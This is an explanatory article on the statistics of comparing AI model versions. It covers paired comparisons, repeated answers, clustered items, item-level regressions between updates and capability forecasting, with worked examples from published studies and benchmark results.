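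When two versions answer the same items, the sampling error in the difference between their scores comes from variation in the true change across items and from noise in each version's answers. The same items are hard for similar versions, so the true change varies little and averaging repeated answers is especially useful. Wang found that answer noise was usually the larger part in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if each answers once and the analysis ignores pairing. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

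Evaluators do this routinely on small benchmarks. Epoch AI says that they usually run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise, although this would take less computation than averaging repeated answers. At temperature zero, a model that would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would do so 40% of the time always gets it wrong. If the probabilities of a correct answer were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, this would remove the answer noise but triple the variance across items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance would be the same as for single answers at the original temperature, but averaging repeated answers could no longer reduce it. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where item noise dominated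 at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, while the total hardly differed.

Using a single answer per item at temperature zero can also give a wrong picture of which items changed between versions. *Beyond the Mean* compared this method with sampling ten answers per item at a higher temperature for its two Llama versions. The single answers showed no change on 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable.

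Training adds another source of variation. Each training run starts from a random seed, which can determine, for example, the order of the training data. Repeating the run with a different seed produces different weights and may produce a different score. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seeds. The number of pairs with significantly different scores was lower than sampling error alone would produce on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, but higher on NQ, a question-answering test. On NQ, therefore, the seeds had shifted the models' scores by more than sampling error can explain.

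Sampling more answers from a model can't average out the effect of its training seed, because every answer comes from the same weights. Adding test items may not either, since one seed can raise or lower results on many items together. This may not matter to a buyer, who is buying the weights from one particular run. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether new training data helped, and to a customer who plans to repeat a fine-tune.

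Successive versions differ in more than their seeds, so the variation between versions is a further level above the variation between training runs.

### A fixed benchmark or a wider domain

The choice of questions matters only if the company wants to draw conclusions about other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that a single score can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that might have been included.

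If the company's software fills in the same 500 forms every month, and those forms are the test, the company needs only the benchmark accuracy. The only sampling error is then the variation in the model's answers to the same form, and averaging enough repeated answers can reduce it almost to zero. If the 500 items are a sample of what customers ask, next month's questions will be different, so the variance across items also adds to the error. The standard errors below assume 500 items whose probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

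| Answers per item | Claim about these 500 items | Claim about all similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 points |

An update can clearly improve a benchmark score even when it is uncertain whether the new version is better at that kind of question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. It leaves the choice of which kind of accuracy to use to the evaluator, who should say which one a result refers to.

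Wang argues more firmly that most evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability and must include the item noise. He makes exceptions where the questions themselves matter, such as a driving theory test with a published question list or a famous open problem in mathematics. Software that has to keep working on known inputs seems to be another exception. Wang is probably right about most published benchmarks, since few people care about the questions in GPQA-Diamond for their own sake.

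The wider claim, however, depends on Miller's assumption that the questions are random draws from a "super-population", which he describes as hypothetical and unseen. Benchmark authors usually write or collect questions rather than drawing them at random, and they often discard those that current models answer easily. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which questions were drawn from a pool of similar ones, but not for differences between that pool and the questions a company's customers ask.

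Keller and colleagues also tried generalised linear mixed models, which use all the answers together to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On results from 22 models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid, but their answers to the same question varied more on the logic set. Collecting repeated answers would therefore improve the precision of a comparison between two versions more on the logic questions than on the table questions.

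### Items that belong together

The calculations so far treat items as independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, translate one problem into several languages or take many tasks from one software project. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. If each group contains *m* items and results within a group have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of

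1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Statisticians call this the design effect. When *ρ* is 0, the grouping makes no difference, and when *ρ* is 1, each group counts as a single item. Miller calculated standard errors with and without accounting for the grouping for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times |
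| MGSM (school maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times |

The 9,622 questions in DROP therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

The standard error of a paired comparison depends on whether the changes cluster. If an update alters how a model reads a certain kind of table, the results on all the questions about one such table may change together. Suppose the company's 500 items come from 50 passages with ten questions each, and changes within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, which raises the paired standard error from 1.6 to 2.7 points. The 3-point gain, which was almost significant, is now barely larger than one standard error.

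Drawing benchmark items from few sources can make scores less precise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school maths problem, all built from a template. A small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, compared with 9.2 points when the sample had ten variants from each of ten templates. The effect was milder on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects: 40 tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

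The usual corrections for grouping need a good number of groups. One of them, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole groups from the test to see how much the score varies. Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the right score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project they never did, because a test that covers a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

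Qiu used the public SWE-bench results of ten earlier systems to predict how much the noise would grow for other systems if a test used fewer projects. For a typical system, the predictions were within 3% as long as the test covered at least two projects, although individual systems varied a good deal. A company that has kept item-level results from old versions can likewise use them to plan its test of a new version, even if the old scores no longer hold.

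### Three successes out of ten, then six

Tests of AI agents often have very few items because each one takes a long time to build and run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

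The success rate doubled from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the 9 successes would be split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.37). The result is therefore compatible with both a large improvement and no improvement.

The usual standard-error formula would give a *p* of 0.16 here, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many results follow a bell curve, but ten attempts are too few for that. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 items and found that the formula's confidence intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.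 If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were certain to be 100%.

For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions. The Wilson interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 is 84% to 100%. It is 11% to 60% for the older Mythos checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

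AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never completed it. If the older one also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines both networks gives a *p* of about 0.07, which is suggestive but above the usual 0.05 threshold. Counting completed steps instead of complete attacks would use more of the data, but the steps are not independent. An agent that gets stuck at step 10 usually misses many of the later ones too, so ten attempts at 32 steps provide much less information than 320 independent results would.

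More attempts would show only which checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. In the variance formula, this test has *K* = 10 attempts and *n* = 1 network, so supporting a claim about attacks on small company networks in general would require testing more networks. When AISI estimates the length of cyber task that models can complete, it accounts for variation both between tasks and between runs by resampling the tasks and then the runs within them. The estimates for the longest tasks still depend on only six tasks.

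### One tested version

More items narrow the error for the version that a company tested, but a benchmark of any size is still a sample of one version. The error from using its score for the next version has two parts:

(error for the next version)² = (change between versions)² + (standard error)²

Suppose the true scores of successive versions typically differ by 3 points. With 500 items and a standard error of 2.1 points, the typical error in using the old version's score to estimate the next version's true score is √(3² + 2.1²), or 3.7 points. With 50,000 items, the standard error falls by a factor of ten, to 0.2 points, but the error for the next version falls by less than a fifth, to 3.0 points.

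The 3-point figure in this example is invented. Testing one version can't provide the real figure, just as tasks from one software project can't show how projects differ. An interval for a future version's score has to be estimated from the score changes between earlier versions. Ten tested releases in a model line give only nine such changes, however many questions each was tested on.

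## What changes item by item when a model is updated

An update that raises a model's score by one point can correct 6% of the items and introduce new errors on 5%, as Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*. They give the example of a virtual assistant that improves on average but stops understanding a user's favourite way of asking about traffic.

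### Negative flips from a new random seed

Negative flips also occurred in language models that came before chatbots. One of these was BERT, which developers fine-tuned for single tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) replaced a fine-tuned BERT with each of five other models fine-tuned for the same task. Across four tasks, negative flips made up between 1.98% and 10.74% of all test items. On the question-matching task, a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but produced negative flips on 2.8% of items, eight times the accuracy gain.

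One of the five replacements was the same BERT model, fine-tuned again on the same data with a different random seed. Changing only the seed produced negative flips on 2.3% to 4.2% of items. In a test of about 400 sentence pairs, average accuracy stayed at 86.03% while 4.2% of answers went from right to wrong, so an equal share must have gone from wrong to right. These classifiers always choose the most probable label, so the flips come from differences between the weights, not from random sampling of answers.

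The flips are also concentrated in certain language patterns. Xie and colleagues generated 500 sentence pairs for each of several patterns. The old BERT made no mistakes on pairs in which a synonym replaced an adjective. A larger BERT got 42% of them wrong, and the average error rate over five seeds was 77%. Most models passed or failed nearly all the pairs for a given pattern, so a user whose texts are full of one pattern could see a failure rate far above the overall one.

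Cai and colleagues measured how many of a new model's errors the old model would have avoided. They compared two programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. The programs were almost equally accurate, getting 91.76% and 91.81% of words right. But switching from one to the other introduced errors on 2.1% of words that the old program had got right, and these made up about a quarter of the new program's errors.

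Developers can reduce negative flips by training for consistency. Xie and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, which removed about a third of the flips on average. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) trained a small add-on for updated large language models and removed up to 40% of the flips on multiple-choice tests. Customers can't use either method unless they can train the model.

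### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known case of a model getting worse, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were prime and half were composite. GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

The paper's first version tested only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model that always answers "prime" would get full marks on such a test without checking anything. They tested 500 composites and found that the March snapshot called almost all of them prime, while the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. In their view, fine-tuning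 had changed the model's behaviour, and there was no evidence that it had lost a capability.

The choice of composites probably explains why the revised paper reports 84.0%, rather than the 50% that a model always answering "prime" would score on a balanced test. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%.

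The few March answers that Chen and colleagues print fit this explanation. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, which are divisible by 2 or 5, but wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. These answers can't settle whether the explanation is correct, since Chen and colleagues read only eight step-by-step answers closely and judged the logic mostly sound.

Combining the figures from both versions of the paper shows what happened inside the score.

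| Numbers | Right in March | Right in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 488 | 12 | −476 |
| 500 composites | 352 | 499 | +147 |
| All 1,000 | 840 | 511 | −329 |

The result depends heavily on the mix of primes and composites in the test. Only about 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the March snapshot would have scored about 73% and the June snapshot about 89%, so the same update would have looked like a clear improvement.

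The June snapshot had also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction had raised the score by 24 points in March but made no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed the change. They doubt that the written steps ever involved real checking, but they agree that such shifts can break a product. A company that had built its software around the March snapshot's answers had a problem whether or not the model had lost the capability.

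Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared successive GPT, Claude and Llama models item by item in *EUREKA*. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, rose by only 0.4 points because gains and losses nearly cancelled in every discipline. They also ran 150 MMMU questions three times each, with identical requests at temperature zero. GPT-4 Turbo's result varied between runs on 11% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's on 26%, so some of the changes in results on individual questions between versions would have appeared without an update.

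### Fifty answers to every question

To separate the two, a tester has to ask each question many times. Say a version answers an item correctly with probability *p*, the next version is no different, and each answers the item *K* times. The standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 71 percentage points for a single answer each, 22 points for ten answers and 10 points for fifty.

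Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu ran each test item fifty times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their August 2026 study, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They used the 500 SuperGPQA questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. In total they collected 135,000 answers.

For each item and each pair of models, Xu and Wu ran Fisher's exact test on the counts of right and wrong answers. If one model was right 40 times out of 50 and its successor 25 times, the test gives a probability of about 0.3% that two equally good models would differ by at least that much. But with 500 items, a 5% threshold could flag 25 that hadn't changed. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold until false alarms make up at most 5% of the flagged items on average.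 An item counts as reliably better or worse only if it is still flagged under this threshold and changed by at least 20 percentage points. It counts as practically unchanged if the whole 95% interval for the change lies within 20 points of zero. The rest are undecided.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
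| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

In each of the nine comparisons, some items got reliably better and others reliably worse. The largest gain in score, 7.3 points, came with losses on 6% of the items. Among the updates that raised a score, the largest share of items lost was 8.3%, on IFBench. Even with fifty answers from each model, Xu and Wu could not classify about a quarter of the IFBench prompts.

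As a check, they pooled the two models' 100 answers to each item, split them randomly into two sets of 50 and repeated the whole analysis. In at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, no item counted as changed. The method practically guarantees this result, because when nothing has changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags any items at all in no more than about 5% of trials. The shuffles therefore don't show that all 457 changes in the nine comparisons are real. Up to about 23 could be false alarms, though the 20-point requirement probably reduces that number.

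Some changes apparently reverse in the next update. On a set of only 100 mathematics problems, results changed on 23 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and on 24 between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but they differ on only 15 between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A customer who skips a release therefore needs to compare the old and new models directly and can't add up the losses from the two updates.

Xu and Wu also simulated a test with one answer per item by picking one of the fifty at random. Of the 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons, the single answers showed 207 in the right direction, 18 in the opposite direction and no change for the other 232. Of the 175 negative flips in the single answers, 87 were on items that had reliably got worse. A buyer who runs a test once on each version can expect roughly half of the negative flips to be real, and can expect to miss many others.

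### When the format causes the failure

IFBench's official scoring program grades every answer twice. Strict scoring checks the answer as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks it again after removing some formatting, such as the asterisks used for bold type.

| IFBench score | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

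Sol scores 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. On average, nearly all of the decline therefore comes from answers that satisfy the instruction once the scoring program ignores formatting. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but software that expects an exact format would fail more often, so the update would be a step backwards for its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier made a similar point about the code test in the first version of the GPT-4 paper. That test counted an answer as a failure if it had explanatory text around the program, even if the program itself was correct.

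These figures may not apply to other models, because Xu and Wu tested only one provider's models at one setting, medium reasoning effort. They also finished all the questions for GPT-5.4 before starting on GPT-5.5, and tested Sol last, between 30 July and 13 August. If OpenAI's serving stack changed during those two weeks, the effect would look like a difference between models, and collecting more repeated answers would not reveal it. Alternating between the models would have reduced this risk.

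### A test of the reliable change index

In April 2026, Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* compared model versions item by item using the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's questionnaire score has really changed. The index divides the change in score by its standard error and counts the change as real if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The paper compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all small open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each model answered 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The average score rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, and by the index, 21% of items changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen.

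These percentages are less certain than they look, because Cacioli used one standard error for all the items in a pair, 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen. These values are so small that a change of two answers out of ten counts as reliable. But for an item that a model gets right half the time, the formula above gives a standard error of 0.22, which is larger than that change. Two identical models would differ by at least two answers out of ten on such an item about half the time, while the index is supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

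The standard error is too small because it is an average over the whole benchmark. Both versions always answered more than half of the items correctly or always answered them wrongly, and these items, which show no noise, pull the average down. The index then applies that average to the items in the middle, which are the noisiest. Cacioli acknowledges the problem of using a single value, but he considers his method cautious because separate values for different levels of difficulty flagged even more items. For items near 50%, the binomial formula implies that the method flags items too readily.

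The Llama count is also inconsistent. The paper reports 426 changed items (21%) in one place, but 321 improved and 270 deteriorated items in another, for a total of 591 (30%). By the higher count, the minor Llama update changed slightly more items than the generational Qwen update, although a generational update would be expected to change more.

Cacioli also ran a shuffle test. It put the most that chance would produce at 229 items in each direction for Llama and 299 for Qwen, whereas Xu and Wu's limit was zero. Qwen seemed to get worse on 254 items, which is below its limit, so at face value chance could account for all of them.

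But the shuffle probably doesn't measure noise. Tossing a coin to decide whether each of the 426 and 560 flagged items got better or worse would give almost exactly the same limits. Cacioli calls the shuffles "block-level", which suggests that he swapped all ten of an item's answers between the versions together. That would reverse the direction of some flagged changes but keep their number the same. If so, Qwen's deteriorations fell short of the limit because its improvements outnumbered them, and the test can't show how many of the flagged changes are false.

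The size of the changes is better evidence. About 300 Llama items and 470 Qwen items shifted by 40 percentage points or more. Even if every item with any visible variation had kept a constant 50% chance of a correct answer, noise would have produced only about 110 shifts that large for Llama and 75 for Qwen. Roughly a tenth of the items for Llama and a fifth for Qwen must have really changed, which supports Cacioli's main claim that small gains in the average hide much larger changes on individual items.

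The losses were also in different subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse in law and better in the other three. Among questions that could show a change in both families, the changes in one family were almost uncorrelated with those in the other (0.11). Knowing which questions a model started getting wrong after one provider's update is therefore of little use for predicting which ones will go wrong after another's.

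Both updates seemed to make the model better on the hardest items and worse on the easiest. Much of this pattern comes from grouping the items by the old version's scores. Items it never got right can only improve, and items it always got right can only get worse. Some items also score ten out of ten by luck and then score lower when rerun, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Floor and ceiling items

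Questions that both versions always get wrong (floor items) or always get right (ceiling items) show no difference between the versions. Together, they made up 52% of the questions in the Llama comparison and 67% in the Qwen comparison.

The share of informative items depends on the models as well as the benchmark. Before their main study, Xu and Wu tried 30 items from each of several benchmarks, with ten answers per model. They counted an item as informative if at least one of the three GPT models got it right between 10% and 90% of the time.

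| Benchmark | Informative items out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (hard) | 21 |
| IFBench | 17 |
| SuperGPQA | 13 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8 |
| IFEval | 8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 |

When Cacioli compared two small Llama models, nearly half of the questions in MMLU-Pro could show a change. For the GPT-5 models, perhaps 7% could, although a sample of 30 leaves a range of about 2% to 21%. A benchmark becomes less able to detect differences between models as their scores approach 100%. A new version could be much worse at hard chemistry and still answer every question on a school chemistry test correctly, so equal scores of 99% on such a test are very weak evidence that two versions are equally capable.

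Ceiling items, which models almost always answer correctly, are still useful to someone who needs those particular answers. A company whose software depends on 50 simple conversions needs to know that the new version still gets them right. The number of times each item is repeated then matters, because ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and fifty out of fifty with a rate of up to 6%.

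Floor and ceiling items also make percentages from different studies hard to compare. Cacioli's 28% for Qwen becomes 86% if those items are left out. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many informative items, so their shares of 12% to 24% are probably higher than a buyer would find on easier work. Studies also use different denominators for negative flip rates. Xie and colleagues divide by all items, whereas *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the items that the old version got right.

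### When the average is enough

The average score is enough to compare two versions when every question is new, the mix of questions resembles the test, and all mistakes are about equally serious. For example, a service that answers thousands of unrelated questions a month will make fewer mistakes with a version that scores two points higher, and users won't notice that some answers have got worse because nobody asks the same question twice.

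Changes on single items matter when people give a model the same tasks repeatedly. Balachandran and colleagues note that users learn which tasks a model does well or badly, and that an update can spoil their experience if answers that used to be right become wrong. They also describe systems in which one model's output feeds into another component. Developers have usually worked around the old version's known errors, so a new kind of error can make the whole system worse even though the model has improved.

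An update can raise a model's overall score but lower its score in the one subject a buyer cares about. In the SuperGPQA sample, GPT-5.5 was 2.3 points better than GPT-5.4 overall but 3.2 points worse on the 57 medical questions. A hospital would want to know about that drop, though 57 questions are too few to conclude much about other medical questions. Sol then scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the same 57.

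A company that can put a price on mistakes can weigh the two kinds of change directly. If *g* is the share of items that get better, *l* the share that get worse, *b* the benefit of each correction and *c* the cost of each new mistake, an update pays off when

*g* × *b* > *l* × *c*

GPT-5.5 did reliably better than GPT-5.4 on 8.2% of SuperGPQA items and reliably worse on 5.0%, so the update is a net benefit as long as a new mistake does less than 1.6 times as much harm as a correction does good. The limit is 2.8 times on Omni-MATH and 1.4 times on IFBench. This calculation treats all reliable changes as equally large and ignores the undecided items. It also assumes that results on the company's own tasks change in the same way as results on the benchmark, which the company can check only by running those tasks on both versions.

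## Predicting a later version's results from earlier versions

Customers can't test a new version on their own tasks before its release, so they have to extrapolate from earlier versions. Average scores across many benchmarks have risen steadily enough to allow a usable forecast, though with a wide margin of error. Earlier versions are less reliable for predicting which questions the next one will get wrong or whether it will stay within its instructions.

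### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a forecast because scores stop rising once models get nearly everything right. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, which links the benchmarks and lets Epoch AI compare two models that have none in common.

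The method adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Each depends on the other, so the statistical model estimates both together. In simplified form, it assumes that

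expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI has set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper the index is based on, uses such series of scores to make simple forecasts of future capabilities.

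### A prediction interval for one model line

OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 150.0, 153.8, 156.2 and 158.6 on the index. The three steps between them are 3.8, 2.4 and 2.4 points, with a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A forecast of the next step has to allow for the variation between steps and for the uncertainty of a mean based on only three of them:

2.9 ± 4.30 × 0.8 × √(1 + 1/3)

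The multiplier 4.30 comes from Student's *t* distribution and replaces the usual 1.96 because three steps give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% prediction interval for the next step runs from about −1.1 to +6.9 points, which puts the next version between 157.5 and 165.5. The interval includes a small decline, even though all three past steps were gains. Most of its width comes from having so few steps, since nine steps with the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval of 0.9 to 4.8 points.

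The calculation assumes that the steps are independent draws from one bell-shaped distribution, and that the next step will come from it too. A new training method or a much larger model could break that assumption. The calculation also ignores the time between releases. At 14 to 15 points a year, 2.9 points is about ten weeks of progress. A successor released six months after GPT-5.5 would gain about 7 points if it kept to the yearly trend, which is just outside the interval.

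The steps between versions are not quite independent either, because consecutive steps share a score and each score is an estimate. If GPT-5.4's score is a point too high, the step from the previous version is a point too large and the step to the next version is a point too small.

A more serious problem arises if the scores come from a table that lists only record-setting models. Suppose four successive versions score 150, 154, 153 and 156. The average step is 2 points. A table of records leaves out the 153, and the remaining steps, 4 and 2, average 3. Such a table never shows a decline, so it makes progress look faster and more regular than it was. The GPT-5 series above has no entry for GPT-5.1. If that is because GPT-5.1 didn't beat GPT-5, the mean of 2.9 is too high.

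### From the index to a particular test

Most customers care about a particular kind of task, not the index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI has fitted a curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score. For example, on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, GPT-5.5 would score about 70%, and its successor's interval would run from 68% to 82%. If the difficulty were 120, the successor would score 98% or 99% wherever it fell in the interval. Real scores scatter around these curves, so the true range is wider.

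Part of the scatter exists because models have different strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Epoch AI's finding that scores also reflect a second dimension, which it called "Claudiness", and tries a version of the index with four abilities per model. Two model versions with the same ECI can therefore differ on coding or on visual puzzles. *General capability*, an essay on how people measure AI progress, objects that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. The interval above treats a step from 150 as equivalent to a step from 158 by convention, but no one has measured whether they are equivalent.

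Results on a single hard task can be much harder to predict than the index. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The error may have made the range easier, but it doesn't explain the gap between Sol and the two Astra models if all three had the same advantage.

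A jump like this can occur even when the model's accuracy on each step improves steadily. If a task has 30 steps and all of them have to go right, a model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes the task in fewer than 1% of attempts. At 98% per step it completes 55%, and at 99.5% it completes 86%. Anyone forecasting from the completion rate would have seen rates near zero until shortly before the model could do the task routinely.

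### A full score from a few items

Once the new version is available, a customer can run a small part of a benchmark and predict the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this with whole benchmarks. Using public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, it finds that two numbers per model and two per benchmark capture most of the variation. Its program, BenchPress, takes a new model's scores on a few benchmarks and estimates the rest. A few scores were also enough to anchor predictions for models from a later period, which is the case that matters for updates. The program flags predictions that the data support poorly, and in those cases the tester should still run the benchmark. BenchPress predicts only overall scores, and if a benchmark is badly made, it will predict the misleading score.

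Other methods work within one benchmark. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes a simple version based on regression:

1. For each item, calculate *x*, the share of earlier models that answered it correctly.
2. Run the new model on a small selection of items.
3. Fit a line that relates the new model's answers on those items to *x*.
4. Use the line to predict its result on every item, and average the predictions.

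If the fitted line is 0.3 + 0.7*x*, and *x* averages 0.6 over the benchmark, the predicted score is 72%. Methods based on item response theory work in much the same way but use an estimated difficulty for each item instead of *x*.

Both approaches assume that items will separate new models as they separated old ones, which is least likely for a model that is better than all its predecessors. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions, the earlier models all get 600 right, all get another 200 wrong, and differ on the remaining 200. A program that selects 50 informative items will take them all from the 200 on which the models differ. If the new model gets all 50 right, the program predicts a score of about 80%, because every earlier model failed the hardest 200 questions. If the new model can answer 150 of those, its real score is 95%. A random sample of 50 would have included about ten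 of the hardest questions and shown that the model gets most of them right.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this by fitting prediction methods on weaker models and applying them to the top 30%. Every method except augmented inverse propensity weighting did worse than averaging the model's results on a random sample of questions, both at estimating scores and at ranking models. Augmented inverse propensity weighting predicts the model's result on every question, then corrects the total by its average error on randomly chosen questions. This correction protects it when the predictions are bad, but its advantage over the random sample was within the margin of error.

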